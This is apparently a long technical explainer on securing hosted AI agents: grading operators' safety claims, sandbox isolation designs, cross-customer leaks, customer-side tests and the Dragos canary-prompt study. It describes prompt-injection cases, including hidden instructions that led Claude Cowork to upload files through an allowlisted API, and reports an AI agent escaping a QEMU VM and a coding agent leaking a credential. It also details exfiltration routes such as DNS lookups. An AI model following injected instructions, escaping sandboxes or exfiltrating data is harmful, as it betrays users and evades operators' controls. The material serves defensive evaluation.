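A reviewer grades each dimension for one particular claim. "Strong" requires documented measurements that others can review. "Moderate" means that the evidence is plausible but incomplete, and "Weak" that it is partial or indirect. "Absent" means that it does not exist, and "Unclear" that the public evidence is insufficient to tell. The rule for combining the grades is:

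L(D) = min { e(d) : d ∈ Rel(D) }

Here D is the claim, and Rel(D) is the set of dimensions any one of which would defeat the claim if it failed. The grade of dimension d is e(d). L(D) is the highest grade the claim can have, which is the lowest grade among the dimensions in Rel(D). A grade of "Unclear" counts as "Absent".

Suppose the operator of the invoice agent claims that a malicious email cannot make the agent forward invoices to a stranger. Its engineers send 500 malicious emails to a copy of the agent with an invented mailbox, and the copy forwards nothing. The grades in this made-up case might be:

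| Necessary evidence | What the operator has published | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Logs of every tool call in the test | Strong |
| Reproducibility | The emails, model version and settings, so others can repeat the test | Strong |
| Attack injection | 500 scripted emails, but no attackers who adapt to the defences | Moderate |
| Transfer | A comparison of the copy's settings with the live service's, but no test on live accounts | Weak |
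| Containment | A statement that the live mail connector limits recipients, without details | Unclear, counted as Absent |

The lowest grade is Absent, so the published evidence does not support the claim, even though the copy resisted all 500 emails. Testing another 5,000 emails would not change that. If the operator documents the limit on recipients and publishes thorough tests of it, containment could rise to Strong, and the claim would then rise to Weak, the grade for transfer. Repeating the attack on live test accounts could raise transfer to Strong and the claim to Moderate.

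The operator could also claim only that the copy forwarded nothing in response to these 500 emails. That claim needs no evidence about live accounts, so it can already be Moderate. Singh and colleagues apply the same reasoning to existing agent tests. Completing tasks on the imitation websites and tools of WebArena and ToolSandbox does not show that an agent is safe with real accounts, because those tests provide no evidence about containing harm there.

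The grades are not probabilities, and a full set of Strong grades would not prove a claim, because the parts may interact in ways nobody examined. A claim's grade also depends on who chooses the necessary dimensions. Singh and colleagues derive them from the threat model and any applicable standards, and they forbid dropping a dimension because its grade is inconvenient. But an operator that leaves its administrators out of the threat model does not need evidence about staff access, so its claim may get a better grade.

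Several overlapping defences are stronger than the weakest of them if each could stop the attack alone. The rule allows for this by counting only evidence that the claim needs. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a network rule that blocked the upload would have protected the credentials even though the model obeyed the prompt. The claim would then need strong evidence about the network rule, but not about the model. If both defences relied on the same component, however, a fault in that component could defeat both.

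Counting "Unclear" as "Absent" is the right default for customers, because they cannot rely on evidence that neither they nor an auditor has seen. It is harsh, though, on an operator that has good evidence but keeps it private.

### Whether publication helps attackers

Operators may be more reluctant to publish exclusions than to name a mechanism, because attackers can use exclusions to find where defences are missing. The Frontier Model Forum lists "meaningful transparency" among the trade-offs in agent security. Sharing working attacks is also dangerous. When Anthropic's staff posted the working phishing prompt on the company's internal Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The staff then added a distinctive marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

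A threat model doesn't need to include working attacks, and keeping its exclusions secret tends to hurt customers more than attackers. An attacker learns little from OpenAI's admission that hidden instructions remain a risk, because anyone can test this by sending an agent an email. A customer has no comparable way to find out whether administrators can read a sandbox's memory.

Publication also gives outsiders a specific claim to test, which a word like "safe" does not. When Claude Code asked users whether they trusted a folder, it implied that nothing in the folder would run until they agreed. Outsiders tested this, and after their reports Anthropic changed Claude Code to ignore the folder's settings until the user accepts. An outside report also revealed the leak through the approved domain.

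The case for publishing a threat model's adversaries, boundaries and exclusions is stronger than the case against it, provided the operator fixes known flaws before describing them in detail.

### Whether the system matches the document

A threat model cannot show that the operator built the system as described. Before the fixes, an accurate description of Claude Code's design would have included the question about trusting a folder, and a reader would reasonably have thought the boundary was sound. The flaw was that the program read the folder's settings during start-up, before it asked the question. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point about the open standards for connecting agents to tools, whose access controls depend on "implementation discipline" as well as on the standard itself.

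An accurate threat model can go out of date when the product changes. Claude Cowork originally ran its agent loop inside the virtual machine. Anthropic later moved the loop outside so that Claude could still respond when the virtual machine failed to start. The company considers the effect on security minimal, but a threat model for the original version would put the loop on the wrong side of the boundary. On 2 December, OpenAI began letting dots sign in to websites with saved passwords, two months after its September post on their security. Readers should check whether the post's section on sign-ins describes this feature.

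Customers can spot changes like these by comparing the threat model's date with the product's release notes. Someone has to test a described boundary, or examine the software that is running, to learn whether the boundary exists.

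## Identifying the boundary that separates one customer from another

A program in a sandbox makes a system call to a kernel when it needs to read a file or open a network connection. A reviewer can find an isolation boundary by tracing one such call to see which software handles it and which other tenants depend on that software. In the invoice task, the model's program has to read a PDF, and five common sandbox designs handle that read differently.

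### One file read in five designs

When an agent in an ordinary container reads a PDF, its system call goes directly to the host's shared kernel. The kernel checks the call against a filter of permitted calls, works out which files the container may see and reads the PDF. In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) consider the filter the most important of these protections, but a strict one stops ordinary programs from working. They cite a count of 224 different system calls needed by a typical Ubuntu Linux installation. An agent may install almost anything, so its operator has to permit most of these calls. A kernel flaw reachable through any permitted call could then expose every customer on the machine.

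gVisor, open-source software from Google, puts a second kernel in between. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that imitates Linux. It intercepts the call and reads the PDF itself, usually after a helper process has opened the file for it. According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, the Sentry never passes a call through to the host. If a program asks for its own process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in a private table and the host's kernel isn't involved. An attacker would have to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in the host's kernel, using only the few calls the Sentry may make. gVisor's *Security Model* lists these as mostly routine operations such as timers, synchronisation and closing files.

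In a microVM, the program's call goes to the microVM's own kernel. If the PDF isn't already in memory, this kernel requests the file's blocks from its disk. The disk is imitation hardware, so the request makes the processor leave the virtual machine and hand control to KVM, the hypervisor in the host's kernel. KVM notifies Firecracker, a process on the host, which reads the blocks from a disk image and copies them into the microVM's memory. The host receives a request for numbered blocks and never handles the program's call.

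An attacker who controls the microVM's kernel has two main ways out. Exploiting a flaw in KVM gives direct access to the host's kernel, while exploiting one in Firecracker gives access only to a process that Amazon's engineers restricted to 24 system calls. They also kept Firecracker small. It has about 50,000 lines of code and emulates only a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. QEMU, the general-purpose program it replaces, has over 1.4 million lines and emulates more than 40 devices.

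A language isolate has no kernel of its own, and its code makes no system calls directly. Cloudflare runs many customers' programs inside one process and uses V8, the JavaScript engine from Google's Chrome browser, to keep each program to its own part of the memory. A program that needs a file has to call a function that Cloudflare supplies, and Cloudflare's runtime fetches the file. An attacker who finds the right kind of flaw in V8 could read another customer's memory without attacking any kernel. Cloudflare surrounds the process with a second sandbox that blocks access to files and the network, but this protects the machine more than the customers who share the process. Cloudflare also runs several copies of the runtime on each machine to limit how many customers are exposed.

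A disk read in a confidential VM follows the same route as in any virtual machine, but the host cannot read or write the VM's protected memory. The VM's kernel therefore sets aside an unprotected area where the host can leave disk blocks, then copies them into protected memory. Since the host could read or alter the blocks before they are copied, the VM has to encrypt its disk and detect tampering. In October 2025 Trail of Bits disclosed flaws in how confidential computing systems used LUKS2, the standard Linux disk encryption, that let anyone with access to the disks extract confidential data and change the contents.

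| Design | What tenants on one machine share | What a hostile tenant must defeat to read a neighbour's data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel, with most system calls open | The host's kernel |
| gVisor | The host's kernel, with few system calls open | The Sentry, then the host's kernel |
| MicroVM | The host's kernel, including KVM | KVM, or Firecracker and then its restrictions |
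| Language isolate | One process and its language engine | The language engine |
| Confidential VM | The host's kernel and hypervisor | The hypervisor, then the processor's memory protection |

In all five designs, tenants may also share a processor, and a side channel in it can leak data without any of these break-ins. Spectre attacks, the best known of this kind, exploit the way processors guess which instructions come next. The guesses leave traces in the processor's caches that a program can read by timing its own memory accesses. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) reports that no complete defence was known for isolates, processes, containers or virtual machines.

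Operators can still make side-channel attacks much harder. Agache and colleagues recommend, among other measures, turning off the feature that lets two programs run on one processor core at the same time. Amazon does this for Lambda, its service for running short functions, but other Firecracker users may decide that the protection isn't worth the lost speed. Customers therefore can't assume these protections are on just because a provider uses Firecracker.

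### Start-up time and memory

Agache and colleagues state that a Firecracker microVM starts its application in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory. In their tests the extra memory was about 3 MB, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. When they started 50 microVMs at a time, 99% of those configured in advance booted within 146 milliseconds. These tests used a stripped-down kernel and no network. A network connection adds about 20 milliseconds, and Ubuntu's standard kernel adds 900. With a production kernel and the usual system software, the fastest start took 150 milliseconds.

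Even a 125-millisecond boot is too slow for some Lambda requests, so Amazon keeps a pool of microVMs that have already booted. The average pool size needed is the number of new microVMs required per second multiplied by the seconds each takes to create. At 8 per second and 0.125 seconds each, the pool needs an average of 1 spare microVM. Faster booting therefore saves money by reducing the pool size, even when customers never wait for a boot.

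A pool also changes what an advertised start-up time means. *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026) reports that Google's software delivers 90% of sandboxes within 200 milliseconds, but these sandboxes were already running in a pool. *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes* (Pei and Block, 2026), which covers another Google product, reports an average of 500 milliseconds in a test that started, ran and stopped 1,000 sandboxes. Neither figure is comparable with Firecracker's boot time, and neither measures the strength of the boundary.

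gVisor's main cost comes while the program is running. *Caging the Agents*, a description of agents deployed in healthcare, puts it at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20–40% on reading files in sequence (*Caging the Agents* (2026)). A model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply, so users of that system would hardly notice. Software builds suffer more, because they read many files and sometimes depend on details of Linux that gVisor imitates imperfectly. Firecracker also slowed disks down in the 2020 tests, to around 13,000 small reads per second on hardware capable of over 340,000, though its developers expected to improve this.

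For very short jobs, the preparation can take longer than the work. *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a lighter alternative, gives the example of a Python program that runs for 50 milliseconds. Isolates need the fewest resources of the five designs to start and keep idle. Carey and Carroll, in *Your agent needs a computer, not a container*, argue that the world does not have enough computing power to give every user's agent its own container. They work for Cloudflare, which sells isolates, but cost still pushes operators towards designs in which tenants share more.

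A confidential VM needs a processor that supports it and must copy data in and out through unprotected memory. It also can't use the ordinary memory snapshots that help other sandboxes start quickly.

### What the large platforms say they use

On claude.ai, Anthropic runs the code Claude writes in a gVisor container whose files last only for the session. Claude Cowork instead uses a full virtual machine, built on Apple's virtualisation software on Macs and Microsoft's on Windows. The virtual machine protects the rest of the user's computer from Claude. It doesn't make Cowork better at separating customers, because no other customers share that computer. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's design would still work if Claude gained full control of the virtual machine's kernel. Neither description covers Claude Managed Agents, the hosted service for developers, so its customers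 can't infer that their "container" uses gVisor.

Microsoft's hosted agent service gives every session its own sandbox with "hypervisor isolation", according to *Introducing the new hosted agents in Foundry Agent Service* (2026). Microsoft calls sharing a container across sessions unsafe because agents run arbitrary code and hold sensitive data. InfoQ (2026) reports that GitHub Copilot's cloud sandboxes use the same infrastructure, so a flaw in it could affect customers of both products.

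AgentCore, AWS's service for hosting agents, also gives each session a separate microVM, according to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*. These are probably Firecracker microVMs, because the service that supplies credentials inside them has the same name, MMDS, as a Firecracker feature. *SideKernel* (2026) lists E2B and Vercel Sandbox as Firecracker users, and Perplexity has said that Computer uses it.

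AgentCore also has a second mode with a different boundary. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* explains that agents in this mode run on ordinary virtual machines in the customer's own AWS account. InfoQ describes several of them sharing one directory. That suits agents working together on one project, but a developer who put two clients' agents there would have to keep them apart by other means.

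Google's answer depends on the product:

- **Agent Sandbox** runs on Google's managed Kubernetes service. Google Cloud says it supports gVisor and Kata Containers, which puts containers inside small virtual machines.
- **Cloud Run sandboxes** start inside a service the customer is already running. They separate untrusted code from the customer's own application, and Pei and Block do not name the mechanism.
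- **Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform** uses "secure container sandboxing", in the words of Google Cloud's *Sandboxes overview*. The phrase could describe gVisor, but it could also describe an ordinary container with a strict filter. The overview links to open-source projects for the underlying architecture, so a determined reader can look further.

Cloudflare uses two isolation designs, virtual machines and isolates, sometimes for the same agent. According to Cloudflare's sandbox documentation, updated in August 2026, each sandbox runs in its own virtual machine. Carey and Carroll recommend running the agent loop in an isolate and calling a container only when a task needs Linux. They want agents to need the container for less than 10% of their work. In the invoice task, the program that reads the PDF might then run in a virtual machine, while the conversation, including the email text, stays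 in an isolate. The question "which sandbox do you use?" therefore needs a separate answer for each component that handles the invoices.

### Which customers the boundary separates

AWS's promise to keep customers apart applies to the developers who build agents, each of whom may have thousands of users. AWS says that AgentCore "does not enforce session-to-user mappings", so the developer's own software has to track which session belongs to which user. If a bug sends one user's request to another user's session, the agent can return the other user's invoices even though the microVM is working correctly.

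File permissions inside the session would not help. AgentCore stores them but doesn't enforce them on its persistent file systems, because everything in the microVM runs as one user. Processes that share a Cloudflare container can connect to each other's local services, according to Cloudflare's *Sandbox security*.

Someone who uses a small company's agent may therefore depend on two boundaries. The cloud provider builds and documents the boundary between developers. The small company's own code has to maintain the boundary between its users, and the cloud provider's security documents contain no evidence about it.

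### The shared systems around a sandbox

Even if every user gets a separate microVM, something has to create it, send it work and collect the results. On each Lambda machine, one process manages all the tenants' microVMs and exchanges messages with a small program inside each. Agache and colleagues say the format of these messages is important for security, because a process shared by many tenants has to interpret what an untrusted microVM sends. A mistake there could let an attacker into the control plane without breaking Firecracker's isolation. gVisor's developers warn of another control-plane risk, that an attacker who compromises the software that launches containers could start one without gVisor.

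Reusing machines saves time but can leave data behind. Lambda runs successive requests for the same function in the same microVM for up to 12 hours. Agache and colleagues illustrate this with a function that adds one to a number each time it runs, so the number keeps rising across requests. If that variable held an invoice, the next request, possibly from another of the developer's users, could read it. AgentCore avoids carrying data between sessions by ending the microVM and clearing its memory. By default, this happens after 15 idle minutes or 8 hours at most, according to AWS. Google's Agent Sandbox can assign an existing sandbox to a new request, so customers have reason to ask what it held before.

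Unused sandboxes kept in a pool are safer than reused ones, provided they start clean. Some operators restore them from a snapshot, a saved copy of a running sandbox. If an operator takes the snapshot after a secret has been loaded, every sandbox restored from it contains the secret. The restored sandboxes may also start with the same random-number state, so two customers could generate the same "random" key unless the software refreshes that state.

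Tenants can still share storage and caches below the sandbox. Firecracker gives each microVM a disk image instead of access to the host's file system, because file systems are large and complex, which gives an attacker more to exploit. Agache and colleagues advise against letting the host merge identical memory pages from different microVMs. Merging saves memory, but an attacker can use small timing differences to learn that another microVM holds the same data.

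The model usually runs outside the sandbox, on graphics chips (GPUs) that Firecracker does not support. Model servers commonly process several customers' requests together to keep these chips busy, and use software to keep the requests separate. They may also cache the computation for the start of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way. If customers share that cache, an unusually fast reply can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text. A microVM around the agent's code does not prevent this leak or a failure in the software that separates requests.

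Credentials need a separate check because any code inside an AgentCore microVM can obtain the credentials of the role that the developer assigned to the agent. If that role can open every user's storage folder, an agent working for one user can open the others' folders too. AWS leaves the developer to limit the role. Larsen Cundric, an engineer at the agent company Browser Use, describes a stricter design in which the microVMs hold no credentials and every outgoing call passes through a control plane that holds them all. This greatly reduces what an attacker gains by taking over one microVM, but makes the control plane a much more valuable target.

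### Three documented leaks between customers

Data can cross between customers without anyone escaping from a sandbox. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the leak to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that its servers used to fetch cached data over shared connections. When a request was cancelled at the wrong moment, its answer could stay in the connection and go to the next user. The bug may also have shown other users the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI fixed the bug with the library's maintainers and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it.

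In January 2024 the security firm Wiz reported a flaw to Replicate, which runs AI models that its customers upload. Wiz's researchers had uploaded a model containing their own code, which ran in a container. That container shared a network with another container, which had an open connection to a queue of work for many customers. The researchers could have read or changed other customers' requests and results by inserting commands into that connection. Replicate then encrypted its internal traffic and restricted what customers' containers could do on the network.

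The third case did cross an isolation boundary. In August 2026, Cloudflare and academic co-authors published a Spectre attack on Workers, Cloudflare's service for running customers' code in isolates. In research from 2024 and early 2025, they had planted a login token in one Worker and read it from another on the same machine. The attack leaked up to 12 bits per second with more than 99% accuracy, according to a summary of Cloudflare's post. At that rate, reading a 300-character token at 8 bits per character would take 200 seconds.

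Cloudflare already had a defence that watches for suspicious Workers and moves them into a separate process. It failed because it moved a Worker only after the current run had finished, and because heavy network activity distorted the measurements it relied on. Cloudflare has since improved the detection, added a V8 feature that makes the researchers' method harder to reuse, and protected each Worker's memory with a key that the processor checks. According to eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker*, the company does not claim that these changes eliminate the risk. The company found no sign that anyone had used the attack against customers in the previous three years.

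### Does established software hold while custom parts fail?

Anthropic reports that hypervisors, gVisor and Linux's system call filter have been dependable across its products. The failure in the Cowork leak was in a proxy that Anthropic had written itself. Anthropic concludes that a company's own components are often the weakest.

The Replicate case fits this well, because the weakness lay in how the company had connected its containers. The ChatGPT leak fits less well because redis-py was an established library, although OpenAI said a change to its own servers had made the fault appear much more often. A processor weakness made the Cloudflare leak possible, and the company's detector missed it. LUKS2 is also long-established, and it failed when people relied on it against an attacker who controls the disk.

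Anthropic's own evidence is also limited. The review of claude.ai concentrated on the parts its engineers had built, so it was more likely to find faults there. An attacker who can send data out through a permitted address has no reason to spend months trying to escape gVisor, so a lack of known escapes partly reflects the easier routes available.

Age alone is a poor predictor of whether isolation software will contain an attacker. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that an AI agent escaped from a QEMU virtual machine but only managed to crash the host against the much newer Firecracker. Amazon wrote Firecracker as a custom component, leaving out most of QEMU's features but keeping the parts of Linux that its engineers thought could take decades to get right, such as the scheduler. Small size and long exposure to attackers are probably better signs of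 strong isolation than whether a company wrote the software itself.

Anthropic's finding is most useful for deciding where to look first. A customer who learns that an operator uses gVisor or Firecracker should then ask mainly about the operator's own code: how it assigns sessions to users, what it reuses, and which credentials each sandbox can obtain. The customer should also ask how quickly the operator installs security fixes for the established components. Amazon's engineers replace the entire system image on each Lambda host instead of patching it in place, then check that the fix has reached every machine. An operator that runs its own Firecracker hosts has to install and verify fixes itself.

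## What a customer or outside researcher can test

Anyone with an ordinary account can check some of an operator's claims about reused machines, credentials and network access. The tester asks the agent to run a few harmless commands in its sandbox and compares the results with the documentation. Language models sometimes invent or tidy up output, so the agent should save the raw results to a file that the tester can download. The tests below only observe the sandbox from inside, without any attempt to break out.

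### What the terms and the law allow

The first limit on testing is the operator's terms of service. Many companies forbid customers to probe their systems without permission, and a customer who does it anyway can lose the account or be sued, even if the probing isn't a crime. Some companies publish a disclosure policy that allows researchers to test within stated limits.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they are allowed to obtain. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing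 and has no force abroad. The UK's Computer Misuse Act, as passed in 1990, makes knowingly unauthorised access an offence whatever the motive.

Listing the settings of one's own sandbox is close to ordinary use, but using a key found there to open the operator's database goes well beyond it. Testers should therefore work only with their own accounts and servers, use invented data and send few requests. If another customer's data appears, they should stop, copy only what a report needs, and tell the operator.

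### The kernel and the processor

On Linux, the command `uname -a` prints the kernel version, and the file `/proc/cpuinfo` describes the processor. If the operator claims to use microVMs on Intel or AMD machines, that file should normally include the word `hypervisor`. It would count against the claim if the word were missing, but finding it proves little because most cloud servers are themselves virtual machines, and an ordinary container on one of them shows the same word.

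Comparing two sessions that are open at the same time is more informative. Linux creates a random identifier each time a kernel boots, which programs can read from `/proc/sys/kernel/random/boot_id`. If two sandboxes have the same identifier, they probably share a kernel, which would contradict a claim that each task has its own microVM. However, two microVMs restored from the same snapshot can also have the same identifier. Different identifiers are only weak support for the claim, because two ordinary containers on different machines would also have different identifiers.

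All these answers come from software that the operator controls. For example, gVisor reports the version of its imitation kernel, not the host's. The operator can configure which processor features a hypervisor shows, so a line in `/proc/cpuinfo` that mentions a TEE is not evidence that the sandbox runs in one.

### Files and processes from an earlier session

To test whether anything survives the end of a session, the tester saves a random string in the working and temporary folders, starts a background process that records the time every minute, and closes the session. A program in the next session then searches for the string and the process.

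If it finds neither, nothing carried over by those two routes on that occasion. The new session may be running on a different machine, so the tester should repeat the search several times at short intervals. A program should do the searching because the agent may recall the string from its memory of past conversations.

Finding the string isn't always a failure. SPACE, for example, deliberately saves sandboxes so that users can resume them. Anthropic says that files on claude.ai last only for the session, so a string that reappeared there in a new session would contradict the documentation. The most serious result would be finding the string while using a second account in a separate organisation. The tester should own both accounts.

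### Credentials inside the sandbox

A tester can store a made-up secret with a distinctive value in the operator's credential store and set it up for use with a server the tester owns. A program then searches for that value in the sandbox's files and environment variables, which are named settings that Linux passes to programs. If Anthropic's vault works as documented, the sandbox contains only a placeholder, and the tester's server receives the real secret.

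If the tester finds the real value in the sandbox, any code running there could copy it, including code the agent wrote after following instructions in a malicious email. The tester may also find a key that belongs to the operator. Its presence is worth reporting, but using it would go beyond the test.

A search that finds no secrets can still miss one that is encoded, or one that a program can request from a local service, as in AgentCore. Finding no secrets also doesn't limit what the agent can do through its connectors.

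### Network destinations and name lookups

A tester can check whether the filter works for web requests by trying one permitted host and one forbidden host, as described earlier for Anthropic's platform. A fuller test also covers name lookups. Before a program contacts a website, it usually looks up the site's numerical address on a name server. If the sandbox forwards lookups for any name, a program can put a few characters of data in the name and send them to whoever runs the name server for that domain, even if the web request that follows fails.

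A customer or outside researcher can test whether DNS lookups get out of the sandbox if they have a domain and can read its name server's log. They run a program in the sandbox that looks up a new random name under that domain, then check whether the name appears in the log. If it does, the sandbox has a way out that the web filter doesn't block. If it doesn't, that route was closed at the time of the test, but other kinds of traffic need their own tests.

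Many agents have a web search tool that runs outside the sandbox, so a visit to the tester's server may have come from that tool. The tester can use a different random hostname for each route to see which one carried the request. The egress proxy may also look up a hostname before refusing the connection, which sends the name outside even though the program has no direct connection.

These tests are worth running even when the documentation calls an environment sealed. In 2026, several AI companies learned that test environments they thought were sealed had been connected to the internet because of misconfiguration. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that models under test had broken into real systems.

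### How files left through an approved address

A network filter can pass all these tests and still let data out, as it did in the Claude Cowork leak described earlier. Hidden instructions led Claude to send the user's files to Anthropic's file upload service using the attacker's key. The proxy let the request through because it checked only the destination, `api.anthropic.com`, which was on the allowed list.

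Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as granting capabilities than as listing safe places. Allowing a domain allows every function reachable there. In this case, permission to ask Claude a question included permission to upload files to any Anthropic account.

The proxy that Anthropic added afterwards rejects other accounts' keys and also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the sender's behalf. Anthropic could not easily have done this checking on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer's program.

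A customer can test for this weakness with two accounts at an approved service. A program in the sandbox uploads a harmless file using the second account's key. If the file arrives, an attacker could receive files the same way. A blocked upload rules out only that function, and a large service may offer many others that strangers can use to receive data, such as comments, shared documents and web forms. Broad allowlist entries, such as Docker's default wildcard for Google services, add many more.

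### Whether deletion takes effect

The tester creates a session with a distinctive file, notes the session's identifier and any download links, and deletes the session. Over the following days, the tester tries the old links, requests the session through the API, searches the account and asks for a data export.

If a customer can still retrieve a deleted file after the operator's stated deletion period, the deletion has failed. Before then, the file may come from a temporary cache. If every attempt to retrieve the file fails, the operator has stopped showing it to the customer but may have only hidden it, and it may remain in backups, in security logs or with the company that runs the model.

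A unique web link inside the file can reveal some of those other copies. If someone opens the link a month after the deletion, a copy survived somewhere. The visit doesn't prove that the operator broke its promise, because another company may have copied the text before the customer deleted it.

### Two million prompts with fake secrets

Security researchers call such a link a canary, meaning a planted item that nobody has an honest reason to use, so any use is a warning. HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, planted canaries on a large scale between July and November 2026 and published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026).

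Moore's team tested inference providers, the companies that run AI models, rather than whole agent platforms. The results still matter for agents because an agent sends its conversation to a model server at every turn. If the operator rents that server from an inference provider, the provider receives the text of the invoices too.

The team sent about two million prompts. Each secret went into one prompt to one provider, according to Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*. The secrets included passwords, web links, references to private code repositories, and working AWS keys that opened only empty accounts. AWS logged every attempt to use the keys, so the team could trace each use to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. A router here is a company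 that passes customers' requests on to providers.

Prompts also contained the address of an image on Dragos's server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. Dragos used these fetches and error messages to trace about 2,000 routes. Several hundred included a system it could not identify.

The canaries exposed three kinds of leak:

- **Break-ins.** Attackers were stealing prompts from three providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dated from mid-July. In the largest, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including about 200 AWS keys. They tried some keys within hours. Faisal reports that one key planted on 21 October was in use the next day and still in use three weeks later.
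- **Resellers.** Sellers on an inference marketplace offered the lowest prices, switched on logging and kept the prompts. One of them, on a home connection in France, typed in passwords from two prompts by hand, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).
- **Ignored privacy settings.** A Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name fetched links from more than half the prompts sent to its models. These included about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or "Zero Data Retention" (ZDR).

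One link appeared in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

### OpenRouter's action and the providers' replies

OpenRouter connects customers to many inference providers. On 22 November it announced that it had removed three of them and withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the company notified all potentially affected customers and is adapting Dragos's method for regular checks. The company found no breach of its own systems.

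The providers that replied gave different explanations. Together AI traced its leak to one of its AI coding agents, which had published a credential in a public code repository. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the credential gave access to a private store of prompt samples, mostly from four days in June and July. An outsider downloaded the samples, which included five of the planted secrets.

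MiniMax, a Chinese AI lab, responded on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted and stored links from some requests, including zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests, and had opened some of them automatically. It said it had disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed and had found no sign that prompts had otherwise reached third parties. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told users of three of them to treat every secret they had sent as exposed.

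Phala, which sells inference inside TEEs, published an incident report. According to Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026), attackers got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, and the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection.

### Who leaked remains partly unknown

A used AWS key is strong evidence that somebody obtained the prompt, but it doesn't identify the company that lost it, because a prompt may pass through several companies that can each read the whole text. Dragos blamed particular providers based on patterns across many keys. In the largest theft, for example, the provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before a model ran, so Dragos inferred that the attackers copied traffic as it entered the provider's systems. This inference is reasonable, but no provider has publicly confirmed it.

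Readers also cannot safely match the companies to the findings. Dragos did not name the three breached providers, and by 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three it removed, which may not be the same three. Miller lists those removed as "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, citing a post on X. The 125 endpoints are an even less reliable guide to which companies the findings concern, because OpenRouter withdrew some only as a precaution. What MiniMax described resembles the behaviour of the unnamed Chinese lab, but Dragos has not said they are the same company.

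An opened link is weaker evidence of theft than a used key, because a security scanner can open links without anyone reading the prompt. The opened link still shows that a system processed the text in a way the customer may have forbidden.

Customers can test for leaks by planting fake keys in an email, a sandbox file and a prompt, with a different key in each. If somebody uses only the key from the sandbox file, the search for the leak can start there. The keys should not give access to anything. Links are a poor substitute for keys because the agent may open them itself while doing the task.

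### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a tester runs n trials and sees no failure. If each trial fails independently with the same probability p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

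After 300 clean sessions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the rate were above 1%, fewer than one in twenty runs of 300 sessions would be clean. The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate, nor does it mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. A 1% bound is loose for a large platform such as Perplexity, which creates 1.25 million new sandboxes a week, because 1% of those is 12,500. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean sessions.

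The same formula gives a bound of about 2.5% on the success rate for the 118 failed attempts by AI models to escape from SPACE, provided the attempts were independent. They probably weren't, because only nine models made the attempts and a model tends to repeat the same methods. The bound also doesn't apply to an attacker with better methods.

The October theft shows a bigger problem with assuming that losses are independent. Every request that Dragos sent during those windows was stolen. A customer who sent 300 canaries to the same provider at other times might have seen no alarm and calculated a loss rate of at most 1%. Spreading tests over months helps detect breaches that come and go.

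Test accounts help much less when someone chooses the victims. Suppose an administrator secretly copies the mailboxes of five customers out of a million. Even if the five were picked at random, a tester would need about 450,000 of the accounts to have a 95% chance of owning at least one that was copied. A real insider would pick a rival company or a former partner, so test accounts full of invented invoices might never be touched, however many there were. Even if the insider did open a test mailbox, the fake keys planted there as a canary would raise no alert if the insider read the invoices and never used the keys.

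## Checking a remote attestation report

Remote attestation can give customers evidence about an operator that testing from inside a sandbox cannot. Suppose the operator of the invoice agent runs the agent loop in a confidential VM and the model on an attached GPU. The customer's software queries the VM for a report before sending the request or the mail token.

### The parties to an attestation

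The usual names for the parties come from RFC 9334, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical specifications. RFC 9334 is informational, so it is not a formal internet standard. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define these roles:

| Role | What it does | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
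| Attester | Produces evidence about itself, such as signed measurements | The confidential VM and its GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce sound evidence | The chip makers |
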